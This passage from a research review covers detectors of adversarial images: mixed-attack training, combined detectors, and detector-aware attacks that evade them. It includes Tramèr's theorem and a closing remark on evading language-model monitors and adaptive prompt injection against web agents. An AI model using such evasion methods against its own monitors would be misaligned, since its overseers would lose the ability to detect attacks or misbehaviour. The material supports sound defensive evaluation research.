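|---|---|---|
| LID | 84.4 → 76.7 | 54.0 → 59.4 |
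| Mahalanobis | 69.6 → 68.7 | 54.4 → 55.2 |
| Steganalysis (looks for hidden signals in the pixels) | 85.2 → 86.1 | 84.5 → 93.4 |
| Text-classifier detector | 87.9 → 92.7 | 86.2 → 67.9 |
| AED-PADA | 94.7 | 99.7 |

The text-classifier detector gains five points on CIFAR-10 and loses 18 on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues suggest that some older detectors do worse partly because the varied selection contained fewer training images in total, and partly because their designs don't suit mixed training. The smaller training set can't fully explain the losses, because steganalysis gains nine points on ImageNet with the same reduction.

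AED-PADA's averages also hide weaker results on particular attacks. On house numbers with ResNet-18, its accuracy is 99.7% on five of the unseen attacks but 74.5% on APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. All seven test attacks use the classifier's gradients and limit how much any single pixel can change, so these averages provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

*NeuroTrace* (April 2026) reports the strongest results from mixed training. The detector represents each run of the classifier as a graph of which units were active and how they are connected, then looks for unusual graphs. When trained and tested on FGSM alone, it caught 91% of the attacked images at a 1% FPR. When trained on a mixture of all six attacks, it caught 100% of the images from each of them. So adding attacks to the training data doesn't always force a compromise. The compromise was necessary in the two-dimensional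 example because attacks A and B both overlapped with the clean data, and there may be much less overlap when a detector uses richer measurements.

*NeuroTrace* also tests detectors on attacks they were not trained on. A detector trained on three white-box attacks, which use the classifier's own gradients, had an accuracy of 98.3% on each of three black-box attacks, which have no access to those gradients. A detector trained on the black-box attacks had an accuracy between 96.7% and 100% on the white-box ones. These accuracies are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that each test used only about 60 images. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, which may have made them easier to detect. Building the graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live uses.

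### Raising an alarm if any detector does

Instead of training one detector on everything, a developer can run several specialised detectors and raise an alarm if any of them does. The problem is that their false alarms add up. Two independent detectors, each with an FPR of 5%, have a combined FPR of almost 10%, and 20 of them have one of 64%. To keep the total at 5%, each detector needs a stricter threshold. (MechAudit did this when it allowed each of its two tests an FPR of 0.5%.)

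If the developer in the two-dimensional example adds a third test for attack C and gives each test a third of the budget, the TPR against A and B falls from 53% to 46%, and the new test catches only 6.5% of C. The loss is larger with ten measurements and ten attacks, each of which adds 2 to one measurement. Ten tests that share a 5% budget would catch about 31% of each attack, less than half of what the right test could catch alone.

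Moayeri and Feizi tried an either-detector alarm against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered images in a model's training data so that the finished model gets a chosen image wrong. They had ten examples each of two kinds of poisoning, and tested on five kinds:

| Defence | Average success rate of the poisoning | Accuracy of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 86% |
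| One detector trained on both kinds | 13.9% | 86% |
| Two detectors, discarding an image if either flags it | 9.7% | 85% |

Two specialists did better than one generalist here, though accuracy fell by about one point. But Moayeri and Feizi don't report how many clean images each defence discarded, so the pair may have done better simply because it discarded more images. A fair comparison would set both defences to the same false positive rate.

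Wang and colleagues recommend a similar pair for image classifiers with many classes: one detector trained on DeepFool and one trained on PGD. Their results suggest that each would catch attacks the other misses, since the PGD detector is nearly perfect on AutoAttack and the DeepFool detector is much better on EAD. But they don't report results for the pair, so we don't know how often it would raise false alarms or whether it would beat the single detector trained on PGD at 0.02.

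### Weighing the detectors differently for each input

Granese and colleagues propose a subtler combination in their follow-up to MEAD. They start with the four small detectors trained on PGD examples with different objectives. For a given input, detector k estimates a probability qₖ that the input is attacked, and the combined score is a weighted average:

q = Σₖ wₖ · qₖ

Granese and colleagues choose the weights for each input with a minimax rule, which minimises the largest disagreement between q and any one detector. They measure disagreement with KL divergence, which was also an attack objective in MEAD.

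Suppose four detectors give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A plain average would be 0.325, because the three low probabilities would outweigh the high one. The minimax score is 0.5. With only two possible verdicts, clean or attacked, the score's largest disagreement is always with the detector giving the highest or lowest probability, so the detectors in between get no weight. If the last probability were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the score would be about 0.15. One high probability therefore raises the score a lot, but it triggers an alarm less easily than in a system that flags an input whenever any single detector does.

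Granese and colleagues compared the combination with NSS, the pixel-statistics detector that had the best overall result on CIFAR-10 in MEAD. These are AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in percent, under MEAD's rule that a detector has to catch every successful attack on an image:

| Attacks | NSS | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 budget of 40 | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| DeepFool | 57.0 | 81.9 |
| HopSkipJump | 66.1 | 86.1 |
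| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ budget of 0.0625 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| The same three and Square, L∞ budget of 0.125 | 9.4 | 88.9 |
| Shifts and rotations | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| CW, L2 version | 56.4 | 53.4 |

The combination avoids NSS's worst failure, on the group of attacks that includes Square, and does well on DeepFool and HopSkipJump, although its four detectors were trained only on PGD. It does worse than NSS on shifts and rotations and on some of the L∞ groups. Granese and colleagues explain that NSS does well on attacks whose norm and budget are similar to those of the attacks it was trained on. They also report that adding NSS as a fifth detector improved the combination on the attacks where NSS had done better.

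NSS is a weak baseline in some of these tests. Over the seven L1 budgets, the combination's average AUROC is 76.6%, compared with 62.9% for NSS. But feature squeezing alone averaged 75.4% on the same groups in MEAD, without training on any attacks. The combination also raises far too many false alarms for most uses. When it is set to catch 95% of the attacked images in the group that includes Square, it also flags 40.8% of the clean ones.

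The minimax rule limits how much the combined score can differ from the four detectors' probabilities, but it doesn't limit how often the detectors are wrong. If all four give an attacked image a 0.1 probability of being adversarial, the combined score is also 0.1. This may be why the result on CW was barely better than chance.

Adding a detector that uses different evidence, as NSS does, should help more than adding another that uses the same evidence. All four original detectors use only the classifier's raw scores, so they can't recover anything the classifier ignores. *Position*, a paper on outlier detection, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. If its raw scores for the aeroplane match those for an ordinary cat, no combination of detectors that use only those scores can tell the two apart.

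## Attacks built against the detector itself

Nearly all the attacks so far, including those in MEAD, ignored the detector. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that meets three conditions at once:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ τ

An attack on both the classifier f and the detector succeeds if the change to the image stays within the perturbation budget, f gives a wrong label, and the detector's score s stays at or below the alarm threshold. Testing with a fixed list of attacks covers only a few of the images within the budget, and those attacks don't use s to choose them. A detector can flag all of these images and still miss others that fool f, and an attacker needs to find only one of those.

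The Odds are Odd, a published detector, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's raw scores change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that noise easily changes the wrong answers CW produces, while the wrong answers PGD produces are unusually steady. Clean images fall in between, so a detector can catch both attacks by flagging anything outside the normal range. But an attacker can aim for the steadiness of a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues did this and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with changes of up to 8/255.

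### The re-test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first attacker used the general CW attack and didn't know a detector existed. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against this attack than people had believed. One of them, a neural network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against CW, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

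KD-BU's density measurement failed in a more basic way. Feinman and colleagues had found that most BIM images had lower density than the originals, but 80% of CW images on CIFAR-10 had higher density, so the score usually ranked them as safer than the originals.

The second attacker knew everything about the detector and could evade all ten. Carlini and Wagner compared the detectors by how much larger the change to the image had to be. Five detectors made no difference, three made a small one, and two helped only on simple datasets. These are the results for three detectors on MNIST, where the average L2 change without any detector was 2.05:

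| Detector | CW images caught when the attacker is unaware | Average change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attacked" class | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate neural network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% | 3.68 |

Dropout uncertainty looks worst in the first test but is the hardest detector to evade in the second. The first column is only a rough comparison, because the detection rates may come with different false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty made the change needed to evade detection about five times larger, though people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

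They nearly overrated this detector, too. Their first detector-aware attack mostly failed because its objective guided the search poorly, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. With a better objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the detector's trained weights secret didn't help much either. A third attacker knew how the developers had trained the extra-class detector but had to train their own copy and develop the attack on that. The attack worked 98% of the time, the same as with no detector, and the average change to the input rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

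Some apparent signs of an attack turned out to be quirks of the data. One detector examined directions in which clean images hardly vary, and on MNIST it found a clear difference between clean and attacked images. The difference came from the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always pure black and which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference disappeared.

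### Detectors that had already faced such attacks

By 2020, researchers proposing a defence usually tried to attack it themselves. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, and got around all of them, even though nearly all the original papers had included tests against attacks designed for the defence. The developers of 12 of the defences confirmed the results.

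One of these detectors accepted an image only if it kept its label under random noise and also lay close to a decision boundary, as clean images usually do. The developers assumed that no attacked image could pass both tests, because one near the boundary should fail the noise test and one pushed far past it should fail the distance test. Tramèr and colleagues constructed images that passed both. The classifier's accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

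In other cases, the developers' own attack was poorly designed. One system had a separate detector for each class and used only the one for the predicted class. Its developers tried to fool all the detectors at once, which was harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. For a speech detector, the original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change to the recording. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, which suggests that the attack was flawed.

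*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports an attack that reduced the accuracy of four more defended classifiers to 0% without triggering the detectors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

AI agents now seem able to automate some of this testing, which Tramèr and colleagues argued was impossible because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In a later version, a group of agents broke 37% of them, and 87% of simplified defences written as exercises. These 2025 figures probably understate what current models can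 do.

### Why a robust detector would be surprising

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that if a detector is robust to changes of size ε, someone can use it to build a classifier, possibly a very slow one, that is robust to changes of size ε/2. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an altered image than to classify it correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original was.

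"Robust" has a strict meaning here. The system must label the clean image correctly without an alarm, and for every image within ε of it, the system must either raise an alarm or give the right label. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the image. If there is no alarm, return the system's label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 for one that raises no alarm, and return its label.
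3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose ε is 8 and images are points on a line, with the clean image at 0. An attacker moves the image to 4, and the detector raises an alarm. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 for a point that doesn't raise an alarm. At least one exists, because the clean image is in that range. The classifier may find a different one, but every point in the range is within 8 of the clean image, so any point without an alarm has the right label. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions, because two steps of at most ε/2 can't add up to more than ε.

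Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender sends each binary digit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but can correct only one.

The search in step 2 has to check every image within ε/2, which is computationally intractable for a neural network, so nobody could use this classifier in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector without an equally fast, robust classifier. Anyone who doubts such a detector must also believe that extra computing time wouldn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doesn't prove this but gives some evidence. Existing training methods can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robust classification is limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector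 did.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he calculated a minimum robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56% at an L2 limit of 4. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that limit.

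For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a slow classifier better than the best one known at the time, often by a wide margin. These are five of the 14:

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
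| KD-BU | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. It is therefore much more likely that the detectors were weaker than they looked than that the researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the researchers may not have intended them that way.

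Passing this check doesn't make a detector robust. The Odds are Odd is one of the two detectors that passed, and detector-aware attacks had already reduced its accuracy to 0%. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't directly cover patches, which testers usually measure by area.

### Telling a strong detector from a weak attack

An attack can fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) distinguish these cases in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

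One way to test an attack is to keep the classifier's inner layers and replace its last layer with a new one that has only two possible answers. The new layer gives one answer for the clean image and many slightly altered copies, and the other for a chosen image at the edge of the perturbation budget. This guarantees that at least one adversarial input exists. If the attack can't find one in the modified system, its failure against the real system is poor evidence of robustness.

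A detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the planted image raises no alarm, and the attack has to find an image that changes the answer without raising one. But the detector may rarely raise alarms on this new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The second version reverses the goal, so the attack has to find an image that does raise an alarm. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

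Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, three of them detectors, and required a success rate of at least 95%. Eleven of these evaluations failed. For one detector, the original attack scored 26% on the first version of the test and 63% on the second, because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% and reduced the system's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

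The other two evaluations passed despite being flawed. One used a valid attack with the wrong labels, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the test was so easy that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An attack that fails the test can still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks did. A poor implementation of an attack can also make a defence look strong, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranks different implementations.

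These checks matter for newer claims that a detector withstands attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector to a classifier already trained to resist attacks raised robust accuracy from 55.9% to 83.1% under a detector-aware attack. With a much weaker classifier, robust accuracy rose from 6.8% to 77.4%. The detector accounts for almost all of the second result, so a planted-example test of the attack would be especially useful in that case.

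### A verifier trained on detector-aware attacks

*Learning to Verify*, a November 2026 paper, trains a verifier on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the right label from images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier. The detection score is one minus the probability the verifier gives the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

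During training, "activation signatures" also guide the attacks. These are patterns of activity inside the classifier that distinguish real members of a class from attacked images that imitate it. The signatures help produce attacked images that resemble the target class in the classifier's internal activity as well as in its final answer.

These are the results when the attacker targets the verifier directly, in percent, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR:

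| Dataset | PGD, L∞ of 8/255: AUROC | PGD: TPR | CW-style, L2 of 3.0: AUROC | CW-style: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 2.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.8 | 41.7 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 79.9 | 46.9 | 87.9 | 62.0 |

The verifier detects PGD attacks far better than the older scores do. When the attacker targeted the older scores directly on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.6% for a simplified Mahalanobis detector, 1.9% for the energy score and 2.7% for the top probability. But the verifier still misses more than half of the PGD images, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it flags images from the CW-style attack less often than clean ones.

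Image size may explain why STL-10 differs. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so the CW-style attack's limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than the verifier saw in training. STL-10's original photographs have nine times as many pixels, which raises that distance to about 5.2. If the experiment used them at full size, the CW-style attack had a smaller L2 budget than the training attack on STL-10. The results in the table would then depend on the budget as well as the norm and the dataset.

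Training against detector-aware attacks accounts for most of the verifier's success. In one experiment, the AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0% without this training. The signatures made detection slightly worse, with an average AUROC of 79.1% compared with 83.2% without them, but they helped the verifier classify clean CIFAR-10 images more accurately.

The PGD result is consistent with Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed 57.2% of attacked images at its actual thresholds, with an FPR of 5.6% and a classifier error rate of 7.0%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of about 30%, well below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison achieved at half the limit. The true figure could be lower, because these attacks targeted assigned classes, and an attacker free to choose the easiest wrong class might evade the verifier more often.

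### What fixed-attack tests can still show

An attacker who knows the detector can still use any published attack, so a detector that fails against one has failed before anyone designs an attack against it. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing a strong general attack first. One of the ten detectors they tested combined several simple classifiers and raised an alarm if any of them did. Even when they trained it on images from the CW attack, its false positive rate against that attack was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, which was enough to reject it without a detector-aware attack.

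Passing a test that uses fixed attacks is much weaker evidence than withstanding attacks built against the detector. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still easy to break in other ways. They recommend keeping fixed-attack results as a basic check and concentrating on attacks designed for the defence.

The same caution applies to language-model monitors. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that informed attackers can evade detectors that read a model's internal states. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attack to one defence raised the attack's success rate from 15.9% to 80.6%.
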